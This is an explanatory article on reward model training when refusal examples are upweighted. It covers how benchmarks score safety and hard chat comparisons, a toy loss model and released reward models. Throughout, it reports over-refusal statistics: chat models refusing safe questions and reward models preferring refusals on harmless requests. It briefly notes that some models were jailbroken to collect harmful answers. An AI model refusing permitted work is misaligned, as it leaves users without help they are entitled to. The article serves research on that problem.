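# Safety and helpfulness trade-offs when refusal data counts for more in reward model training

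## Reward models, refusal pairs and the benchmark scores

A reward model is a language model modified to output a single number instead of text. The number is a score for an answer to a given prompt, and developers train the model to give higher scores to the answers people prefer. It stands in for human judges because training a chat assistant produces more answers than people could read. Researchers call the assistant trained with these scores the policy.

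Some of those preferences concern refusals. An assistant should decline to help build a bomb but should answer a question about killing weeds. To make refusals more reliable, many developers give examples of good refusals a larger share of the reward model's training. They expect higher safety scores on benchmarks, but they often report lower scores on safe requests that merely sound alarming and on difficult chat comparisons unrelated to safety. How much of this trade-off is real depends partly on how the training works and partly on what the scores count, and the scoring method has some quirks.

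### Learning from pairs

The training data come in pairs. Each pair has a prompt $x$ and two answers to it: a chosen answer $y_c$, which a person or another model judged better, and a rejected answer $y_r$. To get from such judgements to scores, developers usually rely on a model of paired comparisons that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling*, set it out for language models. If $r(x,y)$ is the score of an answer, the probability that a judge prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ is

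$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big),$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training adjusts the reward model's parameters $\theta$ so that the recorded choices become as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising the Bradley-Terry loss over the data set $\mathcal{D}$:

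$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_c,y_r)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_c) - r_\theta(x,y_r)\big)\big].$$

The quantity inside the sigmoid is the reward margin, the score of the chosen answer minus the score of the rejected one. A pair with a margin of 0 contributes a loss of 0.69. The loss falls to 0.13 at a margin of +2 and rises to 2.13 at −2, where the reward model scores the rejected answer higher. The loss depends only on the difference between scores, so adding 10 to the score of every answer to a prompt doesn't change it. A score of 4 therefore means little without the scores of other answers to the same prompt.

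Developers put the finished reward model to two main uses. In reinforcement learning, the policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm shifts the policy $\pi$ towards whatever scores well:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big).$$

The second term penalizes the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy's distribution over answers has moved from that of its starting model, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. Without a constraint like this, the policy can drift into odd text that the reward model overrates. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) used $\beta = 0.05$ in its main runs with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common algorithm for this step.

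The other use, best-of-N sampling, does not change the policy's parameters. The policy writes $N$ answers to a prompt and the system keeps the one with the highest score. This can amplify a small bias considerably. Suppose a policy refuses a harmless request 5% of the time and the reward model scores those refusals above good answers. With $N = 16$, the number Malik and colleagues used, the system picks a refusal 56% of the time, because that is how often at least one of the 16 answers is a refusal.

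### Refusal pairs and compliance pairs

A refusal pair is a training pair on a harmful request in which the refusal is the chosen answer. In an example from Malik and colleagues that would qualify, a user plans to make a homemade tattoo gun and asks for a detailed guide. The chosen answer declines and mentions infection, scarring and disease transmission, while the rejected answer cheerfully starts listing materials.

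A compliance pair has the opposite lesson. Its request is safe, the helpful answer is the chosen one and a refusal is the rejected one. Lambert and colleagues show a prompt of this sort from a novelist, who asks how best to describe an assassination in a book. The chosen answer gives advice on setting the scene and building tension, and the rejected answer to a prompt of this type is always a full or partial refusal. (Both examples come from benchmarks, but a training pair has exactly the same form.)

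Each kind of pair corresponds to an error a policy can make. Over-refusal is refusing a request it should answer, and under-refusal is complying with one it should refuse. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) calls over-refusal "exaggerated safety" and tests for it with 250 safe questions, such as how to build a weapon in the video game Minecraft, that share vocabulary with unsafe ones. Meta's Llama 2 chat model, running with its original system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation), fully refused 38% of them and partially refused another 21.6%. A partial refusal both refuses and answers, as in one reply that objected to killing time at the airport and then suggested ways to pass it. The test also includes 200 unsafe contrasts, made with small edits so that, for example, killing a Python process became killing a person. Without these, a model that complied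 with everything would get a perfect score.

Developers can make refusal pairs count for more, which this account calls upweighting, by collecting additional pairs, by repeating the ones they have, or by multiplying the loss on each pair $i$ by a weight $w_i$:

$$\mathcal{L}_w(\theta) = -\frac{1}{\sum_i w_i}\sum_i w_i \log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x_i,y_{c,i}) - r_\theta(x_i,y_{r,i})\big).$$

Including a pair three times in the training data produces the same total loss as giving it a weight of 3, although the order of the training steps differs. In a set of 100,000 pairs with 5,000 refusal pairs, doubling the refusal pairs by repetition or weighting raises their share from 5% to about 9.5%. Collecting 5,000 new refusal pairs gives the same share but also adds new requests and new ways of refusing, so a study that adds data changes more than the weight on refusals.

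### What RewardBench counts

Developers mostly report the trade-off using scores from RewardBench, a benchmark Lambert and colleagues released in 2024. Each item has a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected answer. The reward model scores the two answers separately and gets the item right if the chosen one scores higher. A category score is the percentage of items the model gets right, and random guessing would score 50%.

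The size of the margin doesn't affect the score on this type of benchmark. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a later benchmark, reports a case in which a reward model gave 4.48 to a correct account of Schrödinger's cat and 4.47 to one with a crucial word wrong. That would count as a full win, but in reinforcement learning a difference of 0.01 would do almost nothing to steer the policy towards the correct account.

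The Safety category has 740 items from five subsets:

| Safety subset | Items | Answer that should score higher | Where the answers came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals Dangerous | 100 | Refusal | GPT-3.5 refusals against harmful text from an uncensored model |
| Refusals Offensive | 100 | Refusal | As above |
| XSTest Should Refuse | 154 | Full or partial refusal | Several chat models, with some compliant answers written by hand |
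| Do Not Answer | 136 | Harmless answer, which need not be a refusal | Answers from an earlier data set, the rejected ones flagged as harmful |
| XSTest Should Respond | 250 | Compliance | Several chat models, with a stock refusal where none of them refused |

There are 490 should-refuse items and 250 should-respond items. The stock refusal is a one-sentence apology, and a reward model can get the should-respond items right just by giving that sentence a low score, regardless of the request.

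Lambert and colleagues describe the category score as an average weighted by the number of prompts, so the should-refuse items make up 66.2% of it and the should-respond items 33.8%. A reward model that always preferred the refusal would score 66.2% on Safety (ignoring that some chosen answers in Do Not Answer are not refusals), and one that never did would score 33.8%. A point gained on the should-refuse items offsets 1.96 points lost on the should-respond items. If extra refusal pairs move a reward model from 80% to 90% correct on the should-refuse items and from 90% to 71% on the should-respond items, its Safety score rises from 83.4% to 83.6%, even though it now prefers a refusal on 29% of the safe requests, up from 10%.

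The Safety scores printed in the 2024 paper lean even further towards refusal. Lambert and colleagues list subset scores and Safety averages for eight reward models. The item counts above don't reproduce any of these averages, but swapping the weights of the two XSTest subsets, to 250 for Should Refuse and 154 for Should Respond, reproduces all eight to the decimal. The swap looks like a calculation error, and it can noticeably raise the score of a reward model that favours refusals. For example, stablelm-2-12b-chat gets only 56.8% of the should-respond items right, and its printed Safety score is 82.6, compared with 78.1 using the item counts. Under the swapped weights, a reward model that always preferred refusal would score 79.2%, and a point gained across the should-refuse subsets would offset 3.8 points lost on should-respond items. The paper's Safety scores are therefore not directly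 comparable with scores computed from the item counts, though the subset scores are unaffected.

### Chat Hard

The other half of the usual complaint concerns Chat Hard, a category of 456 comparisons in which the worse answer tends to look good. It has the same weight as Safety in RewardBench's overall score, so a point lost on one cancels a point gained on the other. Thirty-seven of the comparisons come from MT-Bench, an existing chat benchmark, and pair answers with fairly close quality ratings. The other 419 are the whole of LLMBar, a test for language models acting as judges. *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following* (Zeng, Yu and colleagues, 2023) introduced LLMBar. It has 319 adversarial items and 100 "natural" ones, which Zeng and colleagues drew from existing preference data and cleaned up until one answer was objectively better.

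An adversarial item tests whether the scorer detects that a polished answer does not do what the prompt asked. For the largest group, of 134 items, Zeng and colleagues took an instruction and searched the same data set for a closely related but different one. They had a weak model answer the original instruction. The rejected answer is a reply to the related instruction, usually from a stronger writer. GPT-4 wrote the related instruction for another 92 items. For 47 more, it wrote a deliberately unhelpful or incorrect answer that still looked good. Zeng and colleagues constructed the last 46 items by hand.

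Malik and colleagues later used the same method for a category of their own. One item's prompt asks for the reasons for and against using the atomic bomb in 1945. The chosen answer gives arguments on each side. A rejected answer discusses quite competently how the bombings affected post-war international relations, but it answers a different question, even if every sentence in it is true.

Zeng and colleagues showed each candidate from these groups to four ChatGPT-based judges, with its two responses in both orders, and discarded it if most of the eight verdicts were correct. The remaining examples were therefore selected for being misleading, but expert annotators still agreed with each other on 94% of LLMBar.

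This procedure isn't designed to pair refusals with answers, and the guidelines that Lambert and colleagues used to filter their data ruled out refusals as chosen answers outside the Safety category. A reward model that scores refusals too highly must get should-respond items wrong, because the wrong answer in those items is a refusal, but it need not get any Chat Hard items wrong. If the Chat Hard score falls when refusal pairs count for more, the drop may be noise, or it may have a less direct cause, perhaps a shift in what the reward model attends to or less training on ordinary chat.

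### How much of a difference is noise

Treat the items as a random sample from all the comparisons that a category might have contained. The standard error of a score $p$ on $n$ items is then

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

For a Chat Hard score of 75%, the standard error is 2.0 percentage points, so a 95% interval extends about 4 points to either side. At a score of 90%, the standard error is 1.1 points for Safety as a whole, 1.4 for the 490 should-refuse items and 1.9 for the 250 should-respond items, which measure over-refusal most directly.

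The difference between two reward models' scores includes the sampling error of both. For two independent scores near 75% on Chat Hard, the difference has a standard error of 2.9 points. In practice, both models are tested on the same 456 items, and only the items on which they disagree affect the difference. If they disagree on 46 items, the standard error is about 1.5 points. A reported drop of 2 points, or about nine items, could easily be chance in a single comparison, but chance is a less likely explanation if the same drop appears in run after run. These standard errors also leave out variation between training runs, since retraining a reward model on the same data with a different random seed can change its scores too.

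### What later benchmarks changed

RM-Bench also separates requests to answer from requests to refuse, with 157 should-respond prompts and 284 should-refuse prompts. For the safe prompts, Liu and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4o write the chosen answers normally and the rejected ones under an over-cautious system prompt. That prompt told it to refuse whenever it was unsure, to withhold definitions of potentially harmful terms, and to open with a fixed apology before explaining itself. The over-refusals in RM-Bench are therefore fuller than RewardBench's one-line stock refusal, but more alike than refusals from many different models would be. For the harmful prompts, GPT-4o wrote the refusals and an uncensored version of Llama 3.1 wrote the harmful answers.

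Each answer in RM-Bench also exists in concise, detailed plain-text and detailed Markdown versions. Pairing every chosen version with every rejected one gives nine comparisons per prompt. Liu and colleagues call the average accuracy "easy" where the chosen answer has the more elaborate style, "normal" where the styles match and "hard" where the rejected answer has the more elaborate style. Because refusals are often short, a reward model biased towards length may score a long harmful answer above a refusal. On RewardBench, this bias is hard to distinguish from tolerance of harm, but on RM-Bench it appears as a gap between easy and hard accuracy. Pooling the safety prompts would still favour caution, since always preferring the refusal would be correct on 64.4% of them, so results for prompts that should be refused and prompts that should be answered are best read separately.

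The Safety category of RewardBench 2 has 450 items, each with four answers. The reward model must give the correct answer the highest score, which lowers the expected accuracy of random guessing to 25%. The prompts come from CoCoNot, a data set on when models should decline. Malik and colleagues dropped the categories of request where people disagree most about the right behaviour, and they checked every item by hand. They describe each item as having one noncompliant answer and three compliant ones. In their example, the tattoo gun, the refusal is the correct answer.

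Malik and colleagues write that the category tests whether reward models "correctly comply with or refuse" such prompts, but neither the main text nor the appendix on how they built the data describes an item in which the compliant answer is correct. The appendix says that they had to jailbreak some models, using system prompts that override their safety training, to get enough wrong answers, which makes sense only if the wrong answers are the compliant ones. If the data match the description, a reward model that prefers refusal on every prompt scores 100%. Röttger and colleagues wrote their unsafe contrasts to avoid the opposite flaw, in which a model that complies with every prompt gets a perfect score. The score can still reveal a reward model that tolerates harmful answers, but it cannot reveal a preference for over-refusal. If it rises after refusal data is upweighted, the reward model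 may have become better at telling harmful requests from safe ones, but it may equally have just come to prefer refusals.

Evidence of over-refusal has to come from the should-respond items in RewardBench (250 items) or RM-Bench (157 items). Both sets take their prompts from XSTest, so agreement between them is weaker confirmation than it looks.

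## What the training loss predicts when refusal pairs count for more

For a simple enough reward model, one can find the minimum of the Bradley-Terry loss by hand. This minimum accounts for most of the trade-off on safe requests, but not for the drop on Chat Hard.

### A reward model that sees only refusals

A reward model that could detect only whether an answer is a refusal would give every refusal one score and every other answer another. Training would set only one number, the margin $m$, which is the score of a refusal minus the score of an answer that complies. This margin would be the same for a request for a bomb recipe as for a question about weeds.

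Say there are $R$ refusal pairs, each with weight $w$, and $C$ compliance pairs, each with weight 1. A refusal pair contributes $-\log\sigma(m)$ to the loss and a compliance pair contributes $-\log\sigma(-m)$. A pair with no refusal in it contributes the same loss whatever $m$ is, so it drops out. That leaves

$$L(m) = -wR\,\log\sigma(m) \;-\; C\,\log\sigma(-m).$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $wR\,(1-\sigma(m)) = C\,\sigma(m)$, and therefore

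$$\sigma(m^*) = \frac{wR}{wR+C}, \qquad m^* = \ln\frac{wR}{C}.$$

This is the ordinary effect of class imbalance. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes reward model training as logistic regression on reward differences, where a constant fitted alone converges to the log of the ratio between the two classes. With three refusal pairs for every compliance pair, the margin is $\ln 3 = 1.10$, and the reward model predicts a 75% chance that a judge would prefer the refusal on every prompt. Each doubling of $w$ adds $\ln 2 = 0.69$ to the margin.

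Benchmark accuracy depends only on the sign of $m$. Ratios of 3 to 1 and 51 to 49 both give 100% on should-refuse items and 0% on should-respond items.

### Adding an imperfect cue

Real reward models can also read the prompt. Suppose this one gets one extra cue, whether the request looks harmful. The cue is sometimes wrong. For example, a question about killing a Python process would look harmful but isn't. In the training data, 95% of the 1,000 refusal pairs and 40% of the 500 compliance pairs have prompts that look harmful.

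The reward model can now learn one margin for each group of prompts, and the same formula applies within each:

$$m_{\text{looks harmful}} = \ln\frac{950w}{200}, \qquad m_{\text{looks benign}} = \ln\frac{50w}{300}.$$

At $w=1$ these are 1.56 and −1.79, so the reward model scores the refusal higher when the prompt looks harmful and lower otherwise. If the benchmark has the same mix of prompts as the training data, the reward model gets 95% of the should-refuse items and 60% of the should-respond items right.

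| Weight $w$ | Margin for refusing, looks harmful | Margin for refusing, looks benign | Should-refuse accuracy | Should-respond accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.56 | −1.79 | 95% | 60% |
| 3 | 2.66 | −0.69 | 95% | 60% |
| 5 | 3.17 | −0.18 | 95% | 60% |
| 7 | 3.50 | 0.15 | 100% | 0% |

Accuracy stays the same until $w = 6$, where the refusal and the compliant answer tie on benign-looking prompts. Above $w = 6$, the refusal wins on every prompt. With RewardBench's item counts, the Safety score would stay at 83.2% below the tie and fall to 66.2% above it. The margins, however, change with every increase in $w$. The predicted chance that a judge prefers a refusal on a benign-looking prompt rises from 14% at $w=1$ to 45% at $w=5$, but a developer who checked only accuracy would see no difference between those two reward models.

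The sudden jump comes from having only two groups of prompts. A real reward model learns many cues of different strengths, so its margins are spread out. If it can fit each kind of prompt separately, a weight of $w$ adds $\ln w$ to every margin for refusing, which switches the model's preference to refusal wherever the compliant answer led by less than $\ln w$. Doubling the weight flips every safe request on which the compliant answer led by less than 0.69. Should-respond accuracy therefore falls gradually, at a rate that depends on how many safe requests lie close to the boundary.

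### Balance and share

These formulas don't include the number of ordinary chat pairs. With 750 refusal pairs and 250 compliance pairs, the refusal-only reward model learns a margin of 1.10 whether there are 1,000 other pairs or a million. The margin depends on the balance between refusal and compliance pairs, even if safety data is a tiny share of the whole mixture. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes a case at OpenAI in which safety data made up 1% of the reward model's training set and good refusals outnumbered bad ones three to one. That was enough for the resulting policy to refuse every safe prompt in the test, although the reward model scored refusals about level with helpful answers, not 1.10 higher.

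Collecting more data of the same kind doesn't help either, since it leaves the ratio unchanged. In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) make a more general version of this point for direct preference optimization, which applies the same logistic loss to the policy itself. They describe two ways a feature that has no bearing on quality can gain weight. It may differ on average between chosen and rejected answers, or it may correlate with a feature that does matter. Both are properties of the distribution the pairs come from, so a larger sample doesn't remove them.

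Their remedy is to add pairs of equally good answers that differ only in the irrelevant feature, with each answer labelled the winner half the time. The loss gradient on such a tie is proportional to $\tanh(m/2)$, where $m$ is the margin the model currently gives one answer over the other. The gradient is zero if the model is indifferent and grows with the bias. Refusal can't be balanced this way on every request, because it is the better answer to a harmful one. The nearest equivalent is a pair that prefers compliance on a safe request that looks harmful.

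In the worked example, 22,000 extra compliance pairs on benign-looking prompts would take the benign-looking margin from −1.79 down to −6.10 and leave the harmful-looking margin at 1.56. Should-respond accuracy would stay at 60%. Just 248 extra pairs on harmful-looking prompts would cut the second margin to 0.75. (Accuracy would still be 60%, because the sign is unchanged, but a real network could use those pairs to find a better cue.)

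*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) reports that, in fine-tuning language models, 248 harmless requests built around the phrases that set off refusals limited over-refusal better than about 22,000 generic instructions did. This is evidence about policies, so it is only suggestive for reward models.

### An accidental test on a real data set

Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) came closest to testing the log-ratio in a reward model, though their aim in *Patterning in Practice* was to stop a reward model from favoring long, heavily formatted answers. They estimated how each of the 74,508 pairs in Skywork-Reward-Preference v0.2, a public data set, affected the loss on RM-Bench's easy, normal and hard comparisons. They used these estimates to compute a weight for every pair, then retrained a reward model built on Google's Gemma 2 9B with the weighted loss.

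A search for stock refusal phrases found 2,384 pairs where only the chosen answer was a refusal and 3,466 where only the rejected one was. The log-ratio is $\ln(2384/3466) = -0.37$, a mild lean towards compliance. The new weights averaged 0.96 for the first group and 0.51 for the second, raising the log-ratio to about +0.25. Refusal pairs didn't gain weight on average, so the shift came from compliance pairs losing it. Some weights came out negative, and Wang and colleagues swapped the two answers in those pairs. The swaps add equally to both sides of the ratio, so they pull the log-ratio towards zero but can't make it negative.

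The formula predicts that should-respond accuracy will fall but should-refuse accuracy will not. Both predictions held when the two answers had matching styles. Averaged over five training runs, should-respond accuracy fell from 92.2% to 75.4%, while should-refuse accuracy rose from 98.6% to 99.4%. On the easy comparisons, where the compliant answer is the more elaborate one, should-respond accuracy fell further, from 96.3% to 52.2%.

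But on the hard comparisons, where the refusal is the more elaborate answer, the figure rose from 74.9% to 89.1%. If the reward model had simply favoured refusals, all three figures would have fallen. It had instead learned to give short answers higher scores, which raised the scores of refusals because they are usually short.

In a follow-up run that helps separate the two effects, Wang and colleagues reset the weights to 1 for 2,112 compliance pairs (2.8% of the data) in which the chosen answer had at least twice as many words as the rejected refusal. They kept the rest of the reweighting. Calculated from the average weights, the log-ratio returns to −0.37, almost exactly its original value. Should-respond accuracy rose to 83.0% on the easy comparisons and 87.7% on the matched ones, recovering a bit over two-thirds of the lost accuracy.

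The reset pairs also train the model to prefer longer answers, but accuracy on hard comparisons across the whole benchmark barely changed (56.6% before the reset, 57.0% after), so the old length bias does not seem to have returned. The remaining loss probably comes from the other reweighted pairs. More than 10,000 pairs with a much longer chosen answer and no rejected refusal still had an average weight of only 0.56.

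### What the toy model leaves out

The toy model assumes that each group of prompts contains both kinds of pair. If a reward model could tell harmful from safe requests perfectly, every group would contain only one kind, the best margin would be infinite, and the weight $w$ would not affect it. Upweighting therefore acts on the prompts that a reward model can't clearly identify as harmful or safe, and the same imbalance should do less damage to a model that distinguishes them more accurately.

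The prediction also assumes that training reaches the minimum of the loss, but developers often make only one pass through the data. The result then depends on which features the network learns first. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) proves that in a simplified network, a misleading feature that is common and strong enough grows faster early in training than the feature that determines the label. An apology at the start of an answer is easier to learn than whether a request is dangerous. After a short training run, the reward model might therefore rely on the wording of refusals more than the log-ratio suggests, but the theorem concerns general classifiers and nobody has shown this for refusals.

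The toy model also leaves out the content of the answers. It treats all refusals as the same, however curt or preachy, and all harmful answers as the same. *From Approximation to Emergence* notes that if every rejected answer is obviously bad, the data may teach a coarse preference for refusals and little about subtle truthfulness. Such pairs are easy to rank correctly, so they might raise a safety score without teaching the reward model much about borderline cases.

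### Why Chat Hard might move

The toy model can't explain any change in Chat Hard, because it always gives a pair without a refusal a margin of 0.

The simplest possible explanation for a drop in accuracy on chat comparisons is dilution, because chat pairs count for relatively less when refusal pairs count for more. If dilution is the cause, accuracy should fall slightly across all chat comparisons, including easy ones, and adding an equal weight of mathematics pairs should have the same effect. The drop should usually be very small. If refusal pairs make up 5% of the data, doubling their weight reduces the share of everything else by only about a twentieth. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found that accuracy rises roughly with the logarithm of the amount of data, so losing a twentieth of the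 chat data should lower accuracy by about 7% as much as losing half of it would.

Shared surface features could do more. Refusals tend to be short, hedged and cautious, and so are some ordinary answers. Take a reward model that sees only which answer is shorter, and give it 1,000 refusal pairs, 500 compliance pairs and 10,000 chat pairs in which the shorter answer wins 40% of the time. If refusals are always the shorter answer, the fitted margin for shortness is

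$$b = \ln\frac{1000w + 4000}{500 + 6000}.$$

It is −0.26 at $w=1$ and crosses zero at $w=2.5$. At higher $w$, the reward model picks the shorter answer in every chat comparison. Here the share of safety data does matter. With 100,000 chat pairs, the value would not cross zero until $w=20.5$.

Chat Hard scores could rise only if the reward model gave less weight to length and polish. RewardBench keeps the chosen chat answers about as long as the rejected ones or shorter, and in the adversarial items the wrong answer often comes from the stronger writer. Such a model would score higher on those items and lower on ordinary chat, where the fuller answer is usually better.

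Bai and colleagues give an example in which the refusal-like answer is the right one. A user asks how US presidential elections work. The better answer apologises, admits to not knowing and suggests a web search, while the worse one is a fluent explanation with the wrong number of electors. Their reward models scored the fluent answer much higher. Training on refusal pairs that reward apologies would push the scores towards the better answer, but because it apologises rather than because the other answer contains an error.

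If the reward model has a separate detector for refusals, however, then at the exact minimum of the loss, changing $w$ changes only that detector's contribution, and the chat pairs alone determine the margin for shortness. Spillover therefore requires training that stops before the minimum or features that the network doesn't keep separate. The first is plausible because Bai and colleagues and Wang and colleagues each trained for a single pass over the data. The second is plausible because *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) recounts a finding by Beigi and colleagues that answers exploiting a reward model's bias toward flattery occupy nearly the same region of its internal representations as answers exploiting its bias toward length.

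Reward models also tend to exaggerate surface patterns in their data. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) reports that a set of such features correlated at +0.36 with trained reward models' preferences and at −0.12 with human preferences.

The most striking evidence for a rise comes from Tanwar and Atanasova's *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026). They trained small reward models, built on the GPT-2 and SmolLM2 families, on Bai and colleagues' helpfulness comparisons, harmlessness comparisons, or both. Weighting their subset results by the number of items gives Chat Hard scores of about 62% for harmlessness data alone, 36% for helpfulness data alone and 35% for the mixture.

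Tanwar and Atanasova take the first figure as a sign that harmlessness training makes a reward model more robust to misleading answers. Their other results suggest that the harmlessness-only models may simply tend to choose the less impressive answer. That would also explain why these models scored 17.8%, far below chance, on an easy set of ordinary chat comparisons, where the helpfulness-only models scored 87.4%. The mixture showed no rise, so the effect may require training data weighted much more heavily towards safety than developers normally use.

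Wang and colleagues' retrained model fits the same account. On RM-Bench's chat comparisons, its accuracy rose from 29.9% to 65.9% where the wrong answer was more elaborate, and fell from 90.5% to 65.5% where the right answer was more elaborate. They chose the weights to produce such a shift, so the result confirms that a change in the model's preference for length can substantially change hard chat scores, but not that upweighting refusal pairs would cause that change in preference.

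The direction of the effect may also depend on the reward model's existing biases. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models and found that several newer ones already penalise long answers, sometimes enough to score a concise wrong answer above a wordy correct one. A stronger preference for short answers would make these models worse. But adding an expression of uncertainty before a correct answer lowered accuracy by 22.6% on average, so penalising hedging less could still help them.

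The remaining possible explanation is limited capacity. A small network may have to use the same internal representations to judge harm and quality, so that getting better at one makes it worse at the other. Accuracy would presumably fall first on the comparisons that need the finest judgement, which would lower the Chat Hard score, and the effect should be smaller in larger models.

In 2022, Bai and colleagues multiplied the loss on harmlessness comparisons by 10 in models of different sizes. The error rate on helpfulness comparisons rose by 7.4% in a model with 13 million parameters and by 1.5% in one with 52 billion. Dilution was the same in both, so most of the difference must come from model size. Current reward models with billions of parameters are much closer to the large end of that range, so limited capacity alone should add few helpfulness errors.

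Adding a compliance pair for every extra refusal pair would help distinguish these routes. It would worsen dilution and would not relieve a shortage of capacity, but it would largely cancel the push towards short answers, because a compliance pair rewards the longer answer. In the example above, with equal numbers of both kinds of pair, the margin for shortness rises gradually towards zero as their weight grows but never crosses it. If a change in Chat Hard disappears when the compliance pairs are added, it probably came from shared surface features. A change that persists or grows suggests dilution or a shortage of capacity.

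## Comparisons of released reward models

If giving refusals more weight hurts performance elsewhere, reward models that favour refusals should do worse on safe requests and perhaps on Chat Hard. Lambert and colleagues scored more than 80 released models for the first RewardBench, which is enough for a rough check. Newer models replaced these long ago, so the results are mostly of historical interest.

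### Three patterns in the 2024 safety scores

The 2024 safety table has three groups of models. ArmoRM-Llama3-8B, the best reward model overall, did well on both kinds of request, getting 93.0% of the Refusals Dangerous items and 87.2% of the should-respond items right. Qwen1.5-14B-Chat leaned towards refusal (93.0% and 41.6%), and UltraRM-13b leaned towards compliance (18.0% and 94.8%).

The table below gives two models from each group. The should-refuse column pools all four subsets, and the last Safety column uses the true item counts.

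| Model | Should-refuse | Should-respond | Safety, as printed | Safety, recomputed | Chat Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 92.2 | 87.2 | 92.2 | 90.5 | 76.8 |
| Starling-RM-34B | 84.7 | 93.6 | 88.2 | 87.7 | 57.2 |
| Qwen1.5-14B-Chat | 86.3 | 41.6 | 76.3 | 71.2 | 70.2 |
| stablelm-2-12b-chat | 89.0 | 56.8 | 82.6 | 78.1 | 55.5 |
| UltraRM-13b | 39.2 | 94.8 | 54.3 | 58.0 | 58.6 |
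| zephyr-7b-gemma | 40.8 | 92.4 | 52.9 | 58.2 | 49.6 |

(The paper's full listing has slightly different figures for UltraRM, including 30.0% on Refusals Dangerous and 55.5% on Chat Hard, but the lean is the same.)

In *Update src/constants.py*, natolambert (2024) confirmed that the two XSTest item counts behind the printed averages had been accidentally swapped until 9 September 2024, and corrected them in the leaderboard's code. The correction narrows Qwen's lead over UltraRM from 22.0 points to 13.2. Safety scores that other papers copied from the leaderboard before that date are probably also too high for models that lean towards refusal.

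Chat Hard scores don't track which way a model leans. In each group, one model scores well above the other, and the gap between them is as large as most gaps between groups.

### Why a refusal-leaning model did well on Chat Hard

Qwen1.5-14B-Chat scored the refusal higher on 58% of the safe requests, yet ArmoRM was the only open-weight model that beat it on Chat Hard. This seems to contradict the usual complaint that models which lean towards refusal score low on Chat Hard.

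But its subset scores don't look like a good judge's. On the largest adversarial group, where the wrong answer usually comes from a stronger writer, it got 83.6% right, compared with ArmoRM's 67.9%. On LLMBar's natural items, it got 71.0%, compared with ArmoRM's 93.0%. It got only 57.3% on the easy Chat category, where most reward models scored above 90%.

The likely reason is clearer in a smaller model from the same family, Qwen1.5-4B-Chat. On a Chat subset that pairs answers from GPT-4 Turbo with answers from Alpaca 7B, a much weaker model, it picked GPT-4 Turbo's answer only 8% of the time. It got 71.6% right on a subset where the two sides have the same average length. The Qwen models seem to penalise long, polished answers. That would help on adversarial items and would also favour short refusals, so both results may have the same cause, which need not be refusal data.

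There is a further complication, because the Qwen models are chat models trained with direct preference optimization (DPO), not reward models with a scoring output. RewardBench derives a score from the probabilities that they give to an answer:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \text{a term that depends only on } x.$$

The score measures how much more likely an answer is under the trained model than under a reference model, normally the model before DPO. Alibaba didn't document which reference it used. When Lambert and colleagues scored answers without a reference, the 14B model's Chat score rose by 30.7 points, its Chat Hard score fell by 29.1 and its Safety score fell by 30.6. Both sets of scores came from the same network, so much of the pattern depends on how one calculates the score.

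Ten of the listed models got fewer than half of the should-respond items right. Seven of the ten are Qwen1.5 chat models, which scored between 60.3% and 70.2% on Chat Hard. The other three scored 42.3%, 44.7% and 58.6%. Any correlation in these data between refusing and doing well on Chat Hard therefore comes largely from one model family.

Comparing two Beaver models from the PKU-Alignment group at Peking University is more informative. The group trained one on judgements of which answer was less harmful and the other on judgements of which was more helpful.

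| Beaver model | Should-refuse | Should-respond | Chat | Chat Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on harm | 93.1 | 35.2 | 61.7 | 42.3 |
| Trained on helpfulness | 16.5 | 78.8 | 81.8 | 28.7 |

The harm-trained model scores higher on Chat Hard, but still below chance. Its whole advantage comes from the adversarial items (39.8% against 17.9%), and it is slightly behind on the remaining 137 items (48.2% against 54.0%). It is mostly guessing, which gives a higher score than consistently choosing polished wrong answers. In Tanwar and Atanasova's small models, harmlessness training also raised Chat Hard scores and lowered ordinary chat scores. Both cases involve training on harm data alone, a much bigger change than giving some refusal pairs a little more weight.

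### Zephyr alpha and beta

Hugging Face's chat models zephyr-7b-alpha and zephyr-7b-beta come closer to a natural experiment. Both were trained with DPO on UltraFeedback, a large set of answers rated by an AI model. Lambert and colleagues say the models differ only in how the developers filtered that data set, and they attribute alpha's higher Safety score to the removal of refusals. This implies that the filter removed refusals from beta's data, so going from alpha to beta is roughly the opposite of giving refusals more weight.

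| | Alpha | Beta, refusals removed |
|---|---|---|
| Should-refuse | 66.3 | 49.4 |
| Should-respond | 96.8 | 97.6 |
| Safety, as printed | 74.3 | 61.0 |
| Safety, recomputed | 76.6 | 65.7 |
| Chat | 91.6 | 95.3 |
| Chat Hard | 62.5 | 62.7 |

The should-refuse score fell by 17 points, far more than sampling error would explain. The should-respond score rose by 0.8 points, or two items. Alpha got only eight of those items wrong, which left almost no room to improve, so the rise is not evidence that refusal data is harmless to safe requests.

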